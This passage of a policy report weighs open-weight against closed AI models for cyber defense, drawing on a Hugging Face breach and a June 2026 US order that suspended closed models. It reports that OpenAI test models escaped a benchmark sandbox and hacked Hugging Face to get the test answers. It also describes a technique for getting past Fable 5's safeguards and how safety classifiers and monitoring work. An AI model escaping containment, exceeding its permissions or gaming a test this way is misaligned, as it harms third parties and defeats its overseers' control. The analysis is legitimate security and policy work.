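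The investigators first sent the material to frontier models through the providers' commercial interfaces. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The investigators then ran analysis agents built on GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

At that point Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that its public service uses. The models escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They included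 GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype carried out most of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion and reconstructing it with open models when the two companies' teams first made contact. The investigators therefore chose their tools without knowing who had attacked them. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reverses the order of events, reporting that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's announcement.

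The intruder did not benefit from open weights. Hugging Face had suspected either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none, but the intrusion came from a test run by OpenAI, a closed developer. This is some evidence against the critics' third premise, that closed developers monitor or exclude attackers, although the premise concerns customers and OpenAI's security team did notice the activity internally. Other attackers, however, could download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face could, which is why Saxe had called its release an emergency.

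### Why the filters blocked an honest investigation

Hugging Face did not name any provider, as The Stack pointed out at the time, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also called the models unnamed. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a later article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. This is plausible, but Hugging Face's disclosure does not confirm it.

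Two weeks before the breach, Anthropic had explained why its filters stop honest users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block it if it looks harmful. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers are meant to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign.

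Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the US government responded by restricting the model. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that this would flag more legitimate coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned with the classifier on July 1. Blocked requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8. If Opus also refused the investigators, as DeepLearning.AI's article reports, this fallback may not have helped Hugging Face.

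A little arithmetic shows why a filter can refuse an investigator and still be doing what its developer wants. Take all the requests that look alike to the filter, and let q be the share that come from attackers. Let h be the cost of helping an attacker and b the cost of refusing an honest user. Blocking these requests does less harm than allowing them when

q × h > (1 − q) × b, or equivalently q > b / (b + h).

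A developer that considers helping one attacker as bad as refusing 99 honest users should block any kind of request for which more than 1% of senders are attackers. If 2% are attackers, 98 of every 100 users it refuses are honest.

Incident responders do badly under this rule. Their logs contain commands that an attacker might also ask a model to improve, so the logs do little to lower q. The developer probably bases b on an ordinary refusal, after which a programmer rewords a question. But a responder may lose hours while an intruder still holds the company's credentials, and the developer bears none of that loss. Proof of the sender's identity would lower q and proof of an emergency would raise b, but a statement in the prompt proves neither, because an attacker could write the same thing.

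### Hugging Face's access before and after the breach

Hugging Face does not appear to have had vetted access from OpenAI at the time of the breach. OpenAI announced on July 21 that it had added the company to Trusted Access for Cyber as part of its response. There is less evidence about whether Hugging Face had vetted access from Anthropic. Its disclosure mentions no vetted account or request for an override, only that the company was sending feedback to the providers concerned. Its investigators were most likely using ordinary commercial accounts when the safeguards blocked them.

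At least one closed-model option was already available, OpenAI's Trusted Access, which allowed malware analysis. A company as prominent as Hugging Face would probably have qualified. It is less certain that the model would have processed thousands of live attack commands, because vetted access reduces refusals but does not eliminate them.

This exposes a weakness in the critics' first premise, that capable defenders already have closed access. Hugging Face could pay for frontier models and had the staff to use them, but it had not arranged in advance the kind of access that an investigation needs. Critics can fairly reply that this was a failure of preparation, which is easier to correct than a shortage of models.

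The providers have since made accounts approved for defensive security work easier to find. OpenAI urged other defenders to apply for trusted access. The Defense tier of Anthropic's verification program, which dates from October, explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, which would include Hugging Face's investigation. Anthropic offers it to security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers. A defender who first applies during a break-in still has to wait for an answer.

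### What self-hosting kept private

Hugging Face reported that running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also kept the attack data, and the credentials in the logs, from going to an outside provider. Stolen credentials are dangerous to share until they are revoked, and investigators may not know which ones to revoke until they finish the analysis.

Self-hosting added only limited confidentiality. It kept the credentials from one more party, but the intruder already had them. Hugging Face had also sent real attack commands to the commercial providers before their filters blocked the requests, so its statement that data stayed inside can apply only to the later work with GLM-5.2. The team had evidently been willing to use an outside service. It changed models because of the refusals, and confidentiality was an added benefit.

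OpenAI's admission adds another argument for keeping evidence in-house. Until July 21, an investigator who sent the logs to OpenAI would unknowingly have given them to the company whose models carried out the attack. Such a coincidence will be rare, but early in an investigation the victim often doesn't know who is responsible, and so can't be sure which outsiders have a stake in the evidence.

Anthropic's retention rule is an example of what using a hosted model could have required instead. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and its other most capable models for 30 days since June 9. The rule also applies to business customers whose contracts had promised that Anthropic would keep nothing. Anthropic wants the data because some misuse can be detected only across many requests, as when an attacker submits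 hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works.

By default, no employee can read the stored text, and the system deletes it after 30 days. If the automated safety systems flag the text, however, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and Anthropic may keep it longer. An incident responder's prompts can contain highly sensitive evidence, but they are also full of attack commands, so they are among the most likely to be flagged.

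### Closed ways to protect the evidence

Customers soon objected to the retention rule, and in September Anthropic announced a replacement designed with more than 100 of them, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that retained their data. That is better evidence of a need for confidentiality than the Hugging Face case, because these organizations had held back from using a model they wanted. The replacement also shows that a closed developer can respond within three months when large customers complain.

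Under the new system, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software still scans a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, but no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The software sends its warnings to the customer, so if an investigator's logs trigger one, it goes to the investigator's own company. OpenAI had announced a comparable system in August. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes it as safety monitoring that does not retain prompts and outputs.

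Neither system existed at the time of the breach. Anthropic planned to introduce its own in phases during the fall, and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime. Other customers still have to accept 30-day retention. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that the covered models are unavailable under zero retention unless the company expressly authorizes it. A customer with an existing zero-retention contract could keep those terms by using a less capable model such as Opus 4.8.

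Even with zero retention, the evidence still goes to someone else's servers, where a model processes it, and the customer relies on a contract for its deletion. That is enough for many companies, but an organization that is not allowed to send the data out at all still can't use the service.

Using a hosted model through a private cloud reduces the number of outside companies that handle the data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when its models run on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company processes the data instead of Anthropic, and any stored prompts stay with the cloud company. This adds little exposure for a business that already keeps its logs with Amazon, but it is less useful to a government that wants no American company to hold the evidence. An intruder who has stolen the keys to a company's cloud account might also be able to read the investigation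 stored in it.

Two other arrangements could go further. One is a disconnected installation, in which the developer puts a closed model on the customer's hardware with no outside connection. This gives the customer almost as much confidentiality as an open-weight model would. The developer can't see how the model is used and has to trust the customer to guard the weights, so it has good reason to offer this only to a few large clients. The customer also depends on the developer for updates and for whatever filters come installed.

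Confidential computing is meant to give similar protection on a provider's servers. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed area the machine's operator cannot read. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks a signed statement from the chip about which program is running there. The customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. If the program includes a misuse filter that reports to the developer, some information can still leave the sealed area.

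| Arrangement | Where the model reads the evidence | Who holds stored prompts | Can the provider's filters still refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on standard terms | Provider's or cloud company's servers | Provider or cloud company, for 30 days | Yes |
| Zero retention | Provider's or cloud company's servers | Normally nobody | Yes |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Provider's or cloud company's servers | Customer, in its own cloud account | Yes |
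| Disconnected installation | Customer's hardware | Customer | Yes, if the developer installs them |
| Confidential computing | Sealed area on the provider's servers | Depends on the contract | Yes |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Customer's hardware | Customer | No |

The last column matters most for this case. Anthropic notes that its new storage and review options do not change how the model behaves. Even if a closed service had kept Hugging Face's data perfectly confidential in July, the same filters could have blocked the same logs. To replace GLM-5.2 in this role, a closed service would have to keep the data confidential and also let investigators submit the logs. A provider that can see less of a customer's activity may want stricter filters to compensate.

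Self-hosting also has risks. The agent had spread through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, and investigators who run a model on a compromised machine may reveal what they know to the intruder. They need clean machines, which takes planning.

### How much one incident can prove

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in what people conclude from the breach. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that the company's business depends on open models and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already opposed restricting them on safety grounds. Delangue told Forlini that a responder cannot have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident.

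Statements from two other companies support the main facts of Hugging Face's account. OpenAI, which had reason to be embarrassed, confirmed that Hugging Face was using open models when the two teams first spoke. Anthropic had publicly described filters that would produce such refusals. Hugging Face also drew a narrower conclusion than its interests might suggest, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

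David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, went further and argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. The breach is a poor example for his argument, because a closed model with reduced cyber safeguards had just broken into another company to cheat on a test. The incident illustrates both the harm that refusals can do and the danger of removing them. The research firm Forrester similarly observed that the attacking models had reduced safeguards while the defenders faced restrictive ones.

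It is harder to say how much GLM-5.2 added. Hugging Face said the work took "hours" with the model and that such work usually takes "days", but neither figure comes from a closed model working on the same logs. A matched test would give the same events to GLM-5.2, a closed model under vetted access and an older open-weight model, then compare their timelines with one that human experts had checked. Hugging Face reported no such test, which is understandable for a team in the middle of a break-in. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical account Hugging Face published on July 27, describes how the team investigated with GLM-5.2, so outsiders can at least examine the method.

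The marginal defensive benefit of GLM-5.2 depends on what other tools Hugging Face could already use. Those tools don't include the closed models that were blocked for this task, but they do include older open-weight models, one of which might have done part of the job, perhaps more slowly. So the benefit was probably large compared with reading the logs by hand, but we don't know how large it was compared with using the next-best open model.

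We also can't tell from this case how often closed models refuse investigators. Hugging Face did not publish how many requests it made, how they were worded or what share failed. Even if we count the whole incident as one refusal in one attempt and treat it as a random draw, the usual 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. It was not a random draw, because an investigation in which a closed model complied would have attracted far less attention.

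The need is likely to grow. Earlier in July, according to Forlini, the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack. Agents can produce logs faster than people can read them, so responders who aren't allowed to give those logs to a model fall further behind with each such attack.

### Three ways to avoid the same refusal

In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised defenders to choose, check and install a capable model on their own infrastructure before an incident. Four days later, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) turned this advice into a practical guide. A prepared model deals with both refusals and confidentiality, and it keeps working if a provider suspends the defender's account. But it requires hardware, skilled staff and regular rehearsal for an event that may never come. Hugging Face can meet these requirements unusually easily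 because it works with open models every day. A hospital or a town council could more sensibly hire an incident-response firm that keeps one model ready for all its clients.

Before an incident, defenders should decide whose model to trust. Forrester points out that Hugging Face's responders had to weigh a model's supply chain and governance during the incident. Self-hosting kept their data away from Z.ai but could not guarantee that a model trained in China, or anywhere else, would report every event correctly. Investigators can reduce this risk by checking samples of the output against the original logs.

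A provider could instead create an emergency mode for incident responders. An organization would register in advance and name the people allowed to invoke the mode. During a break-in, one of them would confirm the emergency through a separate channel, and the provider would then relax its filters for a few days. The relaxed filters could let the model read and explain malicious material but still block it from writing new exploits. The provider would keep a record and review it afterwards.

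In the filter's arithmetic, registration lowers q and the declared emergency raises b, so the same prompt can pass without loosening the filter for the general public. The separate channel is essential because Hugging Face's intruder had collected credentials, and an intruder with a responder's password might otherwise declare an emergency and get a more helpful model. Vetted access already supplies most of what an emergency mode needs. The emergency mode would add speed and could serve organizations that do not need permissive access all year. It would give them a frontier model, which could outperform GLM-5.2 on a difficult case, but it would not help organizations that cannot send the evidence to an outside provider.

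Better filters would help the most defenders, including those who never apply for special access. A filter could give more weight to the output a user requests. A timeline of 17,000 past events is much less useful to an attacker than a working exploit, even if both requests contain the same commands. Anthropic has promised to keep refining its classifiers to reduce false alarms. Some errors will remain, because an attacker can ask for an "analysis" of a failed attack and use the answer to repair it. Anthropic also chooses how wide to make its safety margin, and it widened the margin in response to June's events. Developers will tend to err towards refusal when one bypass can lead to a government order and a thousand refusals lead only to complaints.

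For a company like Hugging Face, my first choice would be a self-hosted model set up before an incident. I would add a vetted account with a closed-model provider as a second tool, for material the company can share outside.

The self-hosted model is the only one of these remedies that a defender with suitable hardware can start using after the break-in has begun without waiting for anyone's approval.

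That advantage comes from weights that are already public. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2, so any responder with the machines to run it can keep a copy for future incidents, whatever developers decide about later models. Once GLM-5.2 is part of T, a stronger open-weight model adds protection only where GLM-5.2 falls short, for instance if future intruders hide their activity too well for it to trace. Hugging Face reported no such shortfall in July.

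## The US order of June 2026 that switched off two closed models

On June 12, 2026, a US government order made two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable to every customer in every country, three days after their release. The public did not get Fable 5 back until July 1. This happened a month before closed models refused to read Hugging Face's logs. Proponents of open weights had long warned that a provider or a foreign government could cut defenders off, as the order did. How far this supports open release depends on what defenders lost in those weeks and what else they could have used.

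### From the letter of June 12 to the return of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and provided Mythos 5, which has fewer, to only a small number of Glasswing partners. A letter from the US Commerce Department reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) adds that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, kept running.

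The government was responding to the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, giving the government's account, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the technique made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a handful of minor, already known flaws.

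Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws, and all eight models in the test could write the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Kimi comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Anthropic had a stake in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings, also described them as prompts meant to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). If the test is right, attackers could get from other models whatever the order denied them.

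The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 a second letter exempted, for Mythos 5 only, certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then restored that model to some US organizations. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its stricter filter. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, some users complained within days that the model had become worse.

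### How export law reached a model that stayed in the United States

Export controls usually apply to things that cross a border, such as chips or machine tools. The Commerce Department can also require a license for a particular export by sending one company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security, a legal site, notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. A related rule, on "deemed exports", treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

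Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these powers to require a license for all foreigners worldwide.

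Using Fable 5 may also not count as an export, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on a server. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing controls did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a rival could copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The article finds this reply weak, because the same regulations do not treat the release of a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

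An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts made no difference to defenders in the meantime, because Anthropic complied with the government's letter while disputing the reasons for it.

The law applies differently to weights. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export control, because they are the technology itself. But the regulations exempt software that its owner has already published widely. The one US rule that controlled model weights covered only closed models, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. A letter like the one in June might stop an American company from publishing its next model, but it could not disable copies of earlier models on other people's machines.

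### What defenders lost

Glasswing's partners had used Mythos 5 for three days, and many had been working with the earlier Mythos Preview for weeks. The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models would not be affected. If Mythos Preview remained available, those partners lost only the improvement from one version to the next. But The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that European organizations in the project, including NATO, lost access without notice.

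US defenders lost Mythos 5 too, for two weeks, although the order was aimed at foreigners. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says these US defenders included government agencies. Defenders with ordinary accounts lost Fable 5 for longer but probably had less use for it, since its safeguards blocked most security work. They could still have used it to repair code. Anthropic understood the offending technique to be essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws.

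ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had the longest wait. On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the agency would join Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, and the order came before any were in place. The Next Web listed ENISA among the bodies that lost access, but the European Commission said on July 1 that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

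ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had produced version 5.1, which ENISA could not yet use, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The order accounts for only 18 days of the delay. But when it ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over when its foreign partners could have the model, so the government may have kept influencing the timing well into the summer.

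### Reactions from security experts and allied governments

On June 14 a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, sent an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the letter asked them to lift the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed within two days. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the signatories' claim that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Stamos told Axios that the order set a precedent against defensive security research on American models. Moussouris added that any fix that satisfied the government would make the model less useful to defenders.

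Critics of open weights can cite this letter as evidence that experienced defenders who had lost two closed models wanted them back and considered them the best available. Proponents can answer that the signatories had to ask for the models back because they didn't control their own access to them.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and called for diversification, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president for technology, insisted that Europe was not a security risk, China Daily (2026) reported. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and learned that there was "zero chance" of one. Al Carns, a British minister, complained that UK hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off, according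 to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes two remedies that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, pursued in one week. He promoted a joint French and Indian AI effort, which would reduce Europe's dependence on the United States. Then, at the G7 summit in Evian, he led talks on giving allies access to American models through "trusted partners", which would make that dependence safer.

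Some Europeans thought the alarm was excessive. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis argues that the order may have been disproportionate but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. That is probably right about the motive, since the order also cut off Americans. Defenders can lose access to closed models whatever the motive, but the motive matters for estimating how often such orders will come.

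### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The US government had already moved to stop using Anthropic's models before the June order. The Pentagon wanted to use the AI models it bought for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop using the company's models and prohibited defense contractors from using them on government contracts. The digital-rights group EFF points out that the federal government had relied on those models in classified systems for years.

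Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to a later HSF Kramer note, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That argument could apply to any provider that runs its model on its own servers.

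With a downloaded open-weight model, the Pentagon would not have needed Anthropic's continued agreement. Whether that is a benefit depends on one's view of the dispute. A military security team could keep working during a contract disagreement, but the developer would have no way to stop the mass surveillance that Anthropic objected to. A closed model installed on the government's own disconnected machines would protect the team from interruption equally well, and the developer could still refuse to supply the next version.

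The US government now recognizes the problem for its own systems. On June 5, one week before the order that cut allies off, it issued a national security memorandum known as NSPM-11. The memorandum directs the national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers, and to keep operational control of their mission systems so that no vendor can disable them unilaterally. It does not require open weights, because agencies could meet the same need with several closed suppliers and suitable contracts. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends much the same policy to every country that depends on American AI.

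### Several hedges against losing access

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, start from the claim that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defense. The June order showed that the country producing a model can end that access within hours. Attackers still have capable AI, because they can download open-weight models or abuse ordinary accounts on closed ones. A country that loses access can then have to defend itself without advanced AI against attackers who use it.

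Almost no one can protect themselves by building their own frontier model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the cost of training a leading model has more than doubled each year. The paper therefore recommends combining several partial protections.

The first hedge is diplomatic. A dependent country can negotiate guarantees like those that governments seek for energy supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for a breach. This is the only hedge that preserves access to the best models, but the other side can break its promise in a crisis. The authors compare this to satellite navigation. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe built Galileo at great expense because the United States could deny others the use of GPS.

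Bargaining power would make a promise more reliable. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) suggests that Europe build data centers that American AI companies need, so that cutting Europe off would hurt those companies. One reader replied that the June order worked through Anthropic's duty to obey US law, which applies wherever the servers are. The reader is right that hosting a model gives no legal control over it, but Shamir's argument doesn't depend on legal control, because a government may hesitate to issue an order that would badly damage its own companies.

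National control of computing means owning enough hardware to run models for government and critical infrastructure, without trying to train frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for frontier training. Britain is roughly following this approach. A country that does this still depends on others, because the chips are imported and about 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. However, it is harder to switch off chips already installed in a national data center than to switch off an account with a foreign AI provider.

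Smaller countries can pool their capacity, as the EU does with its shared supercomputers. Shamir proposes following the example of the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several governments bought together. Pooling lets each member afford more, but the members have to agree in advance whose emergency comes first, which could be difficult if the same attack hit them all.

Open weights are a further hedge, but using them requires the computing just described. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights locally, own enough hardware to run them, and practice switching over from the closed service. Someone who reaches an open model only through a hosting company can lose it as suddenly as a closed one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips) for its Kimi K3, which is eight times the number Saxe estimated for GLM-5.2, but a small country could still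 afford them.

The paper also warns against spending on AI at the expense of ordinary security. For a country with little money, it says, a pound spent on patching and passwords almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models.

### How much an open-weight copy would have helped

The notation for marginal defensive benefit can include the risk of losing access. Let c be the closed model that a defender relies on, and let w be the share of the year in which c is unavailable. T is again the defender's full set of tools, m the open-weight model, and P the protection that a given set of tools provides. The average benefit of holding m is then

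(1 − w) × [P(T + m) − P(T)] + w × [P(T − c + m) − P(T − c)].

The first term is the benefit in normal times and the second is the value of the hedge. An 18-day outage makes w about 5%. In the invented example with 100 flaws, the closed model found 80 and the open model added five more. If the closed model becomes unavailable and the defender has nothing else, the open model adds all 60 flaws it can find, and its average benefit rises from 5 to 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 60 = 7.75. If the defender also has an account with a second closed provider, so that the open model adds only six flaws during the outage, the average is 5.05 and the hedge adds almost nothing.

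Most defenders were in the second position in June. GPT-5.5 remained available in Europe, and Shamir judged it comparable to Fable 5. He concluded that Europe was not significantly worse off in the short run, except in some cyber defense. OpenAI was already offering vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, so a closed model could partly fill that gap too.

This reassurance fails if one order removes every American closed model, because the second provider would be lost along with the first and the benefit in the formula would return to 7.75. Accounts with two companies under the same government are therefore not fully independent. Some evidence suggests that both could be lost together. On June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was initially limiting its newest models to a small group of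 partners. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. However, Rozenshtein noted in June that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar export controls on comparable models. A general cutoff would also be expensive, because foreign customers bring the American companies a growing share of their revenue.

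An average doesn't show how urgently each team needs a model. A team searching its own code for old flaws can usually wait 18 days, at the risk that an attacker finds one first, but an incident responder with an intruder in the network cannot, and a second account may take time to approve. The hedge is therefore most valuable to responders, who also have the strongest reason to self-host because closed models may refuse their requests and their data is confidential.

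Defenders who used open weights as a fallback are harder to find. Woodward and Rogoyski, Shamir and the German Marshall Fund all discuss alternatives to the missing models, but none names a defender who switched to open weights for the June work. Open weights would not have fully replaced Mythos 5 either. Even Kimi K3, which Moonshot released only after the outage, completed a simulated network break-in once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. That test measures attack, and much defensive work is easier. Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting logs, prioritizing patches and reviewing code often need no frontier model, though they call a weaker fallback "a floor, not parity" for harder work.

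The June order is good evidence that defenders can lose access to closed models. It is only weak evidence that they needed open-weight models when that happened, because for most of them an account with a second closed provider would have cost less and given them a stronger model.

### Chinese weights as a hedge against American orders

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organizations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries. Only the US and China produce frontier models, so a European ministry following this advice would add a Chinese supplier to its American one. Using a Chinese AI service would send the ministry's data to a company under Chinese law. With a downloaded Chinese model, the ministry would still have to trust how the developer trained it, but it would have a supplier outside American control and keep its data at home. No closed service offers both,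 and for governments that refuse to depend on Washington alone, this is the best argument for open weights to come out of the June order.

The order made the combination more attractive. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* argues that foreign customers began to look for more reliable suppliers, and that open models appeal to them because no country can suddenly ban their use. The claim about bans is too strong, because a government can forbid its own agencies and companies to use or host a model, although it cannot stop a copy in another country from running.

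Beijing could also end the supply of new models. Compliance Week notes that China has had rules for releasing AI models since 2023 and would need to add only a few provisions to control whether weights leave the country. Woodward and Rogoyski imagine this happening after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Copies that defenders already hold would keep working, but they would become less useful as a backup each year as attackers obtained better tools and software changed.

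The United States considered restrictions of its own. The reports that prompted the July open letter hosted by Microsoft also led the Little Tech Association to write to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and companies. The association argued that a model controlled or operated remotely by a company in an adversary's country could justify stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure. Public weights that an American company runs on its own machines should not, it argued, unless the foreign developer keeps some control or can see the data. This distinction is useful to defenders because an adversary can switch off or monitor a service it operates, but not a downloaded copy.

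No general ban had followed by mid-October. Under the procurement bans that Zhou described, US agencies and their suppliers may have to avoid Chinese models, but private American security teams and foreign governments can still run them.

A stricter American policy would still affect foreign users who rent these models from American hosting companies. They could then lose both the closed model and its replacement to orders from the same government. Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to keep the weights on local disks, next to machines that can run them, protects against both orders, as long as the defender downloads the weights while they are still available.

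## Measured performance and price of open and closed models on security work

A stored copy of an open-weight model helps a defender only if the model can do the job and the defender can afford to run it. Several groups measured performance and price in 2026. Most tested how well models attack, because an attack clearly works or fails and a computer can score the result. Fewer tested defensive work, and their results favor open models for some jobs and closed models for others.

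### How AISI measured the capability lag

The head-start argument relies on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months. AISI got the lower figure by giving each model 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and working out what a compiled program does. It graded 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten, and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then found closed models with similar success rates and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model five months older.

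The upper figure comes from simulated company networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. On a range named The Last Ones, the model starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The results don't show whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

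AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has only a few of them. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, open models lagged by six to 10 months, so the gap has since narrowed. But AISI warned that this trend could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

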